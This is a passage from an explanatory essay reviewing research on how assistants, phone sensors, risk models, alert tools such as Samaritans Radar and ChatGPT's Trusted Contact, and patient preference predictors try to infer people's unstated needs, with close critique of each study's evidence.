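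The researchers compared several questioners on 250 incomplete requests. The same coding agent did the work each time.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5 | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full request | 0 | 41.6% |

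CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. The paper reports 88%, which is CLARITI's score as a share of the score for full requests, but asking nothing would already achieve 54% by that measure. CLARITI completed only three more requests than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking 41% fewer questions. It sometimes asked none, including on one request where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions.

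Only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 were answerable. When the researchers trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless material. But the share of answerable questions had fallen only to 34%. GPT-5 nano had the same share, and the agent completed 29.6% of requests with its help, so something else about CLARITI's questions must also have become worse.

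The user in these experiments was another copy of GPT-5 that had access to the full request. A real user may have closed the window that showed an error message, or may know something useful that she never wrote down. The study is good evidence that a model can recover information that a user has but left out. It could not test whether questions reveal a need she hasn't noticed, because any question about something missing from the full request counted as unanswerable.

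### How often assistants ask

Most people use a general assistant, not a model specially trained to ask questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model scored the replies, deducting points, for example, when an assistant asked a question but missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored under 10% and almost never asked questions.

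Newer models did much better. Four models from 2025 scored between 62% and 81%: GPT-5, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 67%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a limit on the length of the reply. A user who asks for a short answer may not realise that this also makes the model less likely to ask her a question.

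These scores do not measure how often assistants ask when they should not, because every request needed clarification. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a useful answer straight away, even if the assistant has to make assumptions.

The tests that developers use may also discourage models from asking questions. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviews systems that answer questions from tables of data, and uses Taylor's levels to explain why a request may differ from the need behind it. In all but two of the benchmarks it analyses, most requests had more than one possible interpretation, yet the benchmarks largely checked results against a single reference answer. A system will do well on such a test if it guesses the expected interpretation, but may get no credit if it asks the user what they meant.

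Guessing what a user wants can cause harm in real use. In an example from Gomm and colleagues, a public-health officer planning a traffic policy asks for the average level of nitrogen dioxide in each borough. The average depends on where the sensors are, so it may be a poor measure of the air that most residents breathe. A system that asked what the figure was for could warn her before she used it.

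### Finding needs in what people have already said

A model can also look for needs in an ordinary conversation, without asking further questions. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this at the cybersecurity company eSentire, using transcripts of twelve roughly hour-long interviews in which staff described how they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first listed the software features people had asked for. It then combined the interviews with a description of the company's existing tools to infer "latent requirements", meaning useful features that nobody had requested.

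One interviewee wanted information about analysts' performance in one place. The model inferred that the company could also produce notes for one-to-one meetings automatically, and use software to transcribe analysts' calls and assess their quality.

Two experts at the company rated 104 of these suggestions. They thought similar shares would save time (73% and 77%), but one gave the highest rating to 27% of the suggestions and the other to 57%. They agreed only moderately about which ones would save time, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A manager who consulted only one expert might therefore have chosen a noticeably different set of features. In about half of their comments, the experts said that the explanations lacked technical detail, and in some they said that the company's tools could not do what the model proposed.

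Nobody built the features, so we don't know whether they would save time. Even if they did, they might not meet a need. Automatic assessment of every call, for example, might save a team leader hours each month but make analysts feel constantly watched. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity to introduce software, but acknowledge that a better definition would also consider whether the people affected find the software acceptable.

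The model was also too quick to assume that people wanted automation. Its instructions for the first list told it to include only explicit requests, but 66% of its false positives were tasks that people had merely said they did by hand. Some of those people may have wanted the task automated, but others may have had good reasons to keep doing it themselves.

### Letting people check the model's version

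In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requests each for a new program for writing code. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, revised the requests using some information about each person's background. The participants themselves then judged the revisions against their original requests.

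Participants generally preferred the revisions, including on how well they expressed the intended meaning. In 43% of the 130 cases, participants said the revision had added something important they hadn't mentioned, and in 35% they said it had helped them understand their own request. They reported errors in only seven revisions (5%), though nine comments described some loss of meaning or focus.

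The ten more experienced participants found six errors in 50 revisions, while the other 16 found one in 80. The less experienced participants probably missed some, though GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes with the experienced group's requests. People who struggle to say what they want may also struggle to notice when a model gets it wrong, so their approval is weaker evidence that the model succeeded. Mircea and colleagues add that participants knew an AI system was involved and may have rated its work generously out of deference or politeness.

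### When a suggestion creates the want

A participant who says an addition is important may have wanted it all along and forgotten to mention it, or she may have started to want it when she read it. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the only record of what she wanted beforehand is a short request that doesn't mention the addition.

Suggestions can still help because people usually find it easier to recognise something than to recall it. If a designer asks the teacher to list everything she wants from a hearing aid, she may forget the roar of the wind on her morning walk, but remember it as soon as someone mentions wind. This can work even for tacit knowledge, as with Polanyi's witness, who could assemble a likeness of a face she could not describe. An early search program by Oddy similarly showed people documents and learned from their reactions instead of making them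 write a precise query.

But people also accept plausible claims about their own minds too easily, as many did with the messy crib and the swapped photographs. Users could accept a language model's fluent suggestion in the same way, especially if it mixes something they said with something they didn't.

A user's corrections are often more informative than their agreement. One of Taylor's librarians described a man who wanted information about "contact terminals". The librarian suggested a spring type and then a soldered type, but the man rejected both and explained that he meant a wrapped type. His answers showed that he had a definite idea, and that the librarian's suggestions had helped him express it without replacing it.

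Researchers could use decoys to test how strongly users' agreement indicates that a model has understood them. They would mix the model's additions to each user's request with equally plausible ones it had written for somebody else. If users accepted 43% of the additions meant for them and 40% of the decoys, their acceptance would be almost no evidence of understanding, but it would be much stronger evidence if they accepted only 5% of the decoys. Some decoys would happen to fit, so the comparison would slightly understate how well the model understood users.

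A want that began with a suggestion can still be worth satisfying. If a chatbot tells the teacher about a device that sends the television's sound straight to a hearing aid, and she can then follow her programmes, the device has met a need even if she had never heard of it before. As with the hearing aids she could try at home, her immediate enthusiasm is weak evidence that the device will help. It is weaker still if the chatbot described only one product or is run by a company that profits from the sale.

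The order of the questions can reduce the risk. A model could first ask the teacher what her evenings are like, and keep her answer in her own words so she can compare later suggestions with it. It could then offer several explanations, including some unlikely ones, and make it easy for her to reject them all. If she agrees with every one, the model should ask about a particular evening before recommending anything.

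## Phone sensors and Samaritans Radar as ways of watching instead of asking

Even the best interviewer needs the person to answer. Observation seems to avoid this problem, because a device or a friend can pick up signs of a need that the person has not noticed, cannot describe or does not want to mention. It also now requires little new equipment, since many people already carry sensors that record how they move, when they sleep and whom they call.

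### How a phone's data become an estimate of depression

A sensor records behaviour, and somebody has to infer the need from it. This is fairly easy for lack of sleep. If a watch records four hours of sleep a night for two weeks, a doctor has good reason to worry even if the wearer feels fine. Depression is harder, because a man who stays at home for three days may be depressed, ill or finishing a report. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on phone-based support for cancer survivors, points out that 500 steps can mean different things for people with different habits.

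Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, followed 15 adults with recurrent depression for up to a year. Their method shows how researchers make the inference:

1. A watch recorded movement and heartbeats, and a phone recorded calls, messages and the use of apps. Participants also recorded short spoken answers each day, which software analysed for qualities such as loudness, ignoring the words.
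2. The researchers reduced these recordings to 130 numbers for each day, such as the time spent on calls and the regularity of the person's movements. Some of the numbers recorded gaps in the data, because a person who is withdrawing may stop wearing the watch.
3. Every evening, participants rated two symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, from 0 to 10. The sum of the two ratings was what the program had to predict.
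4. For each person separately, the program learned which combinations of the 130 numbers went with high or low ratings, using at least 60 days of data.
5. The program then predicted that person's ratings for the next 30 days. The researchers compared its errors with the errors from guessing the person's earlier average every day.

Eleven participants supplied enough data. Simple models predicted better than the personal average for eight of them, and more flexible models did so for a different but also eight-person group. Where the models helped, they reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a scale from 0 to 20. So a year of sensor data added something useful to a couple of months of asking for some people, but almost nothing for others.

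### Testing the programs on new people

*PULSE* traces this research to StudentLife, a study that found links between college students' phone data and their depression, stress and grades. Later studies often reported high accuracy. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, a systematic review, describes one that identified people with significant depressive symptoms with 98% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

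A program can do this well by learning the habits of one group of people. If everyone in the study attends the same university, staying up late may indicate depression in one month and exams in the next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, therefore tested 18 depression-detection algorithms on users and years that the algorithms had not been trained on. The data came from phones and fitness trackers that *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) says 497 students at the University of Washington used between 2018 and 2021. According to *PULSE*, many of the results on unfamiliar datasets were near chance, even though all the students attended one university. (The pandemic fell in the middle of those years and kept healthy students at home too.)

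*Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that only 2% of passive-sensing studies checked their models on outside data, and that the typical study had about 60 participants. Most of the high published accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well a program would work for new people.

Two studies did test their models on people whose data had not been used in training. Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, trained models on watch and phone data from 195 depressed people and tested them on another 50. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, used much more intrusive data. With the participants' consent, an app captured their phone screens every five seconds for 28 days, and AI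 models used the images to predict whether they would report suicidal thoughts in the next questionnaire.

Both studies used the AUC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when someone reported sadness than to one when someone reported none. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the program had to detect | Tested on | AUC |
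|---|---|---|
| Happiness, from watch and phone data | New people | 0.51 |
| Sadness, from watch and phone data | New people | 0.57 |
| Energy, from watch and phone data | New people | 0.59 |
| Suicidal thoughts, from screenshots | The same people, on later days | 0.83 |
| Suicidal thoughts, from screenshots | New people | About 0.50 |
| Suicidal thoughts, from a simple search for certain words | New people | 0.62 |

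The score for sadness is low partly because Akre-Bhide and colleagues counted even "slightly" sad as sad. When they compared only people who answered "extremely" with people who answered "not at all", the score rose to 0.71. The 0.83 for screenshots may overstate how well the program works. Some participants have suicidal thoughts much more often than others, so a program can score well by identifying those participants, without detecting when anyone's thoughts change. Jacobucci and colleagues ran separate checks for this problem.

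Language models may help programs work for people they were not trained on. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model describe a person's sensor data in ordinary words, such as a routine breaking down, and then predict symptoms from the description alone. On groups it had not been trained on, its errors in predicting depression were 3.2% to 9.6% smaller than those of the best methods without language models. Those methods had transferred badly, so its errors may still be large.

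### Learning from the answers it is supposed to improve on

In all these studies, the researchers judged their programs against what people said. The students in GLOBEM filled in depression questionnaires, and Jacobucci's participants rated statements such as "I want to die". If a participant plays down her distress, a program will learn to reproduce her understatement, and the researchers will count that as a success. Some of Jacobucci's participants had a reason to understate their distress, because staff contacted anyone who reported strong suicidal thoughts. Staff had also explained beforehand that they could limit confidentiality if they were concerned for a person's safety.

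In principle, a program could learn the signs from people who answer honestly and then recognise them in someone who doesn't. But these programs do worst with new people and best after weeks of a person's own answers, and someone who is hiding something will not give reliable answers. Sensors therefore seem to work best for the people a doctor could most easily have asked.

The main argument for sensors is that few people want to answer questions six times a day for years. A person who answers honestly for a month could then let her phone track changes, and a doctor could ask her about them. How much this would add is uncertain. Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) noted in *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* that researchers did not yet know whether sensors improved on short, repeated questionnaires. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes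 and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, a 2026 study of mostly healthy people, found that phone data added only modestly to what could be predicted from the severity of someone's symptoms at the start.

### Predicting suicide attempts from medical records

Predictions can be checked against hospital records instead of questionnaires. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a program that predicted suicide attempts from patients' diagnoses, medicines, past visits, age, sex, race and neighbourhood. The program ran at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for 296 days and made predictions for 77,973 patients. Doctors did not see the predictions, so the program could not influence the outcomes.

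In the group with the highest predicted risk, there was one recorded attempt within 30 days for every 271 patients flagged. The program did better at predicting suicidal thoughts, with one recorded case for every 23 patients flagged. The researchers could not count deaths by suicide because the hospital had no data on causes of death, and its records would also have missed patients who went to a different hospital after an attempt.

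The program's predictions were still useful. In parts of the hospital where staff did not ask every patient about suicide, the tenth of visits with the highest predicted risk included 29 of the 58 cases in which an attempt followed, a likelihood ratio of about 5. Where staff did ask everyone, the top tenth included only 7 of 45 cases, a ratio of about 1.6. In psychiatric care the AUC was 0.54, little better than guessing. Many psychiatric patients share the same warning signs, and treatment may have prevented some of the predicted attempts.

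Walsh and colleagues think one attempt in 271 is good enough for screening. They point out that when doctors introduced screening for abnormal blood fats to prevent deaths from heart disease, the equivalent figure was 418. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such programs in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, and consider the programs too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The average likelihood ratios for a high-risk result were between 6.5 and 9.9, which would be strong evidence if the condition were common. But if 1 in 10,000 people will die by suicide in a year, even a ratio of 10 raises the risk only to 1 in 1,000. Among people recently treated for self-harm, the same ratio raises the risk of harming themselves again within a year from 16% to 66%.

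Predicting suicide has long been difficult. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. It concludes that hospitals should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of sorting patients by risk.

Both sides have a point because, as with chatbots, how much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. It is ordinary medicine to ask 271 people a kind question, but it would be monstrous to lock up 270 people to prevent one suicide attempt. In either case, it would be a mistake to withhold help from people who weren't flagged.

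*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a suicide risk model in neurology clinics. The model flagged 596 visits, about 8% of the total. In a random half of those visits, a warning popped up on the doctor's screen, and in the rest the doctor saw only a small notice in the patient's file. Doctors decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice, although they documented only about half of the assessments prompted by the pop-up.

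The records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days, so the trial could not show whether the warnings prevented any. The program's predicted risk averaged just over 3%, or about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the program probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. In the 2021 test, too, attempts followed only about 0.4% of the visits it rated above 3.2%, at least where staff did not already ask everyone.

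Even with this monitoring, the doctor still had to ask the patient about suicidal thoughts, and the patient could deny having them. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* explains that in ordinary care an assessment may stop when a patient denies such thoughts on a questionnaire. It describes another trial, which will test whether a prediction from the patient's records can prompt staff to continue.

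### What friends and relatives can see

A friend has advantages over a program, since she knows what a person is usually like and can ask him what is wrong. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and low. Others would do better on highly desirable or undesirable traits, because people find it hard to be objective about their own.

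In Vazire's account for the Association for Psychological Science, people's ratings of their own intelligence and good looks had almost no relationship to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so vanity alone doesn't explain the errors. People close to them gave even more flattering ratings on average, but still rated the most intelligent people higher than the rest.

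In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of their own daily behaviour with other people's ratings of it. Vazire later summed up this and related work by saying that, across traits in general, people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. How well others judge a person also depends on their relationship to that person. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire says that strangers and even friends find it hard to judge traits that are both internal and sensitive, such as insecurity, and that the best judge is probably someone very close.

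A husband may therefore be right that his wife has become short-tempered and is no longer coping at work, which she would not like to believe about herself. He should be more hesitant to tell her that she isn't really sad. Vazire advises trusting people about their own emotions, which fits the weak results of programs that try to detect sadness from watch data.

This advice is about what people know, and someone who is hiding her feelings still knows them. If a patient denies suicidal thoughts while pacing and wringing her hands, what a nurse sees may be more useful evidence than the patient's answer, even if the patient is the better judge of her own feelings.

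### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool meant to help Twitter users notice when friends were in distress. According to the Samaritans press release, once a user signed up, an algorithm searched the tweets of the people that user followed for particular words and phrases. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* gives "help me" and "hate myself" as examples. When the algorithm found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

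The user receiving the alerts had agreed to this, but the people whose tweets the algorithm searched had neither agreed nor been told. According to *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition asking Twitter to block the tool, Radar was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts by the day after the launch. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* says press coverage was mostly positive, while the great majority of tweets about the tool were very negative.

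Besides raising the issue of consent, critics objected that a bully or stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and get an email whenever their target was at her weakest. They also feared that people would censor their tweets, which would make Twitter less useful to those who went there for support.

Samaritans replied that the tool only gave people a second chance to see tweets they might have missed. The tweets were already public, and The Drum's *Samaritans suspends controversial Radar app* (2014) reports that the charity insisted the alerts went to followers, not to its own staff. The charity also thought data-protection law would probably allow the scanning because lives were at stake. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* explains that anyone who objected could opt out by sending the charity a direct message. According to the digital-rights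 organisation EDRi, the only other way to avoid the scanning was to make all one's tweets private.

A woman who tweets "hate myself" at two in the morning may expect a few friends to see it before it disappears under other people's tweets, but she probably doesn't expect her former husband to receive it by email, even though the charity was right that the tool revealed nothing secret. Opting out was a poor safeguard because she first had to learn that the tool existed and then contact a suicide charity to say she didn't want its help.

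The scientific evidence for Samaritans Radar was also weak. Samaritans cites a 2013 study that found an association between rates of tweets from people who seemed at risk and suicide rates. An association between rates does not show that software can tell which person is in danger.

Samaritans suspended the tool on 7 November, nine days after launching it, citing serious concerns from people with mental health conditions. A week later it apologised and said it should have consulted more widely. On 10 March 2015 it closed the tool permanently and deleted all the data. Nine days was far too short a time to find out whether the alerts had helped anyone.

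### Alerts from chatbots

AI companies now face a similar decision when their software detects distress. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult ChatGPT user name someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The feature, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, is the opposite of Radar in most respects.

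| | Samaritans Radar | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The person who wants to receive alerts | The person the alerts are about |
| Who can receive alerts | Any follower who signs up | One adult, who has to accept |
| Does the person know? | No | Yes, and ChatGPT warns them before any alert |
| Who decides to send an alert | An algorithm | Trained staff, after software flags a conversation |
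| What the recipient sees | The tweet | A notice that the person discussed suicide, without a transcript |

OpenAI says it tries to review each case within an hour, and it admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through. Another drawback is that a user who thought she was confiding in a machine may find that a stranger has been looking into her case.

For teenagers, the choice belongs partly to their parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported in 2025 that parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert about a high-risk conversation, but not the full transcript. In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" if a young person is seriously discussing suicide and nobody can reach the parents, though this was not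 company policy at the time. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*, Meta announced a related Instagram feature in February 2026 that alerts parents when teenagers repeatedly search for subjects such as suicide.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how well Trusted Contact works. The company told NPR (2026) that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. ChatGPT had not mentioned the feature to NPR's reporter, several other users, or a colleague who opened a new account. When asked about it, the voice version suggested that the user was thinking of another app. OpenAI says the feature does not yet work by voice. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, told NPR that she wants to see research before believing that it saves lives.

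People who have been suicidal seem to like the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they can think clearly. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, found this in focus groups with members of peer support groups. But the participants had already told others about their suicidal thoughts. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant, because many of them believe they are a burden. Sophie Rottenberg might well not have named a contact.

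### When someone would rather not be noticed

Asking permission makes an alert system fairer, but the people who conceal the most are then the least likely to be covered. A company could reach more of them by sending alerts without permission, as Radar did, but this might not detect more distress if people stopped talking as a result.

Radar's critics predicted that people would talk less openly if they knew their words could trigger an alert. The best evidence for this is indirect. People were more guarded with an animated interviewer when they thought a person controlled it, and many patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what a doctor will do. Neither finding shows how many chatbot users would stop talking about their troubles if OpenAI might contact their families. OpenAI could find out by telling a randomly chosen group of users about alerts before the rest, then comparing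 how openly the two groups talked. If people stopped mentioning suicide, the number of alerts would fall, and OpenAI might mistake this for success.

Hiding a need is also sometimes reasonable. A man who tells a chatbot, but not his employer, that he is depressed may be protecting his job. A woman with passing thoughts of death may already have a therapist and see no reason to frighten her mother. Neither is obliged to share every feeling with whoever could help, and their need does not give other people a right to know about it.

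The case for respecting their silence is weaker when someone is in immediate danger, because a person who dies cannot change her mind. Even then, it matters who gets the alert. A teenager in despair over his father's violence could be worse off if the alert goes to his father. An aunt or a school counsellor would be safer, but software that has processed only a few messages may be unable to determine this without asking him whom he trusts.

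Adults who choose a contact in advance may also change their minds. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, so someone could agree to alerts in March, when she is well, and cancel them during a crisis in June. Her earlier decision was probably better considered, but the company would be taking on a lot of responsibility if it held her to it. Her contact may also have become unsafe to tell. ChatGPT could ask her why she is removing the contact and whether she wants to choose someone else.

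## Predicting what a person would choose from a model of them

Doctors may have to decide whether to keep a patient alive when she is in a coma and can't say what she wants. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who collapsed at home with a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

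Most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard's factual question, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

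### How well relatives guess

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked each patient's surrogate to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve the guesses.

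Some evidence suggests that conversations help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. But *I Wish I Knew* describes evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so a conversation could make a couple more confident without making them more accurate.

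Even 68% may overstate how much relatives know about patients' wishes. A stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 76.5% agreement between 200 patients and their surrogates. Its counts also show how often someone would have been right by always giving the patients' most common answer.

| Choice in the scenario | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
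|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Surrogates did slightly worse than a stranger who knew only what most patients wanted. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates guessed this. Agreement was at best slightly better than chance, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.18. Surrogates are most valuable to patients with unusual wishes, but these surrogates rarely recognised such patients.

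### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives do little better than a general rule, doctors could try using a rule. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very crude one. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both scores were higher than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

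The rule used no information about the individual patient, so it was bound to be wrong about people who disagreed with the majority. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule made the same prediction for the other 25%.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics went with which choices. A doctor would then enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely the patient was to want the treatment.

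Critics object that even a correct prediction could fail to respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* frames the worry as whose values guide the decision, the patient's own or those of people who share her age and race. The strictest version of this view counts only reasons the patient would have accepted. Insurance status, one of the suggested inputs, may help predict whether a patient would refuse tube feeding, but she would hardly have considered it a reason to refuse.

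Another objection is that people care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided. S might have preferred her husband's mistaken guess to a computer's correct one.

These objections show that a prediction should not settle the matter by itself, but they are less convincing as reasons to ignore it. If S's husband and parents each have a plausible story about her, it helps to know that nine in ten similar women would refuse the treatment, although her family may know something that puts her in the other tenth.

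### A model built from the patient's own words

Earp and his colleagues propose a personalised version, which they call the P4, to meet the objection about autonomy. It would start with a general language model and train it further on material about one person. They suggest several kinds:

- emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- the person's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
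- her choices in games that make her trade one consideration against another, to reveal values she may be unable to put into words
- what her relatives say about her, perhaps after she has lost capacity

The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want the decision made (including how far to involve her family), and how certain and strong these preferences were. Her writing might show that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most young women would not.

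Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warned that the model might default to the views most common in its general training data, which would make it useless for patients with unusual views. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how much weight the model gives to personal material, and that only experiments can show whether this is enough.

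Starke and Jox also doubted that the model could understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it could at least supply reasons for people to assess. In their example, it cites an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father. Relatives could check that the email exists and decide how much it matters, but they could not tell whether the email had affected the prediction, because a model, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. In John's case the email is better evidence than the prediction, and a program that only searched his messages could have found it.

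Surrogates may not want to be bound by a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not have used one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would likely have chosen.

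### Tests of patient predictors

Nobody has yet published a test of a complete personalized patient preference predictor (P4), but researchers have tested simpler predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data typical of medical records, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

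The demographic model also beat the partners, so this result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea at least as much as the personalised one. Whether 70.6% is impressive also depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70% did, a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 28 choices that a patient had made between cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' choices, and real people may choose less consistently.

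*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney after seeing 20 of that person's other decisions. The examples made little or no difference. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of decisions when people had to choose one patient or the other, so the examples contained the information needed, but the language models failed to use it.

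All these tests check predictions against what healthy, or at least conscious, people say they would want. Earp and colleagues explain that a better check is hard to find because a patient who dies cannot say whether the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. They suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, but even then predictions would be checked against what the patient says.

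### Simulating a thousand people

Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly as simulations of people answering ordinary survey questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and then asking follow-up questions. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they did the tests again.

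The researchers simulated each participant by giving a language model the transcript of that person's interview and telling it to answer as the person would. An early version of the paper reported 85% accuracy on the social survey, which others have often repeated. The researchers had divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency over two weeks, because it seems unfair to expect a model to match someone's answers better than she matches them herself. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure therefore did not mean 85% of the model's answers were right.

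A later version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, reports the accuracy before this adjustment. Dividing each figure by 79.5% gives the last column.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
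| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The adjusted scores look high partly because the baseline is high. A program that always gave the most common answer, with no information about the individual, would score 75%. Using the interviews closed half the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. This is a real achievement, but a smaller one than it appears from the 87% score alone.

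The adjusted score can exceed 100%. Suppose someone is unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its adjusted score is 80/68, or 118%.

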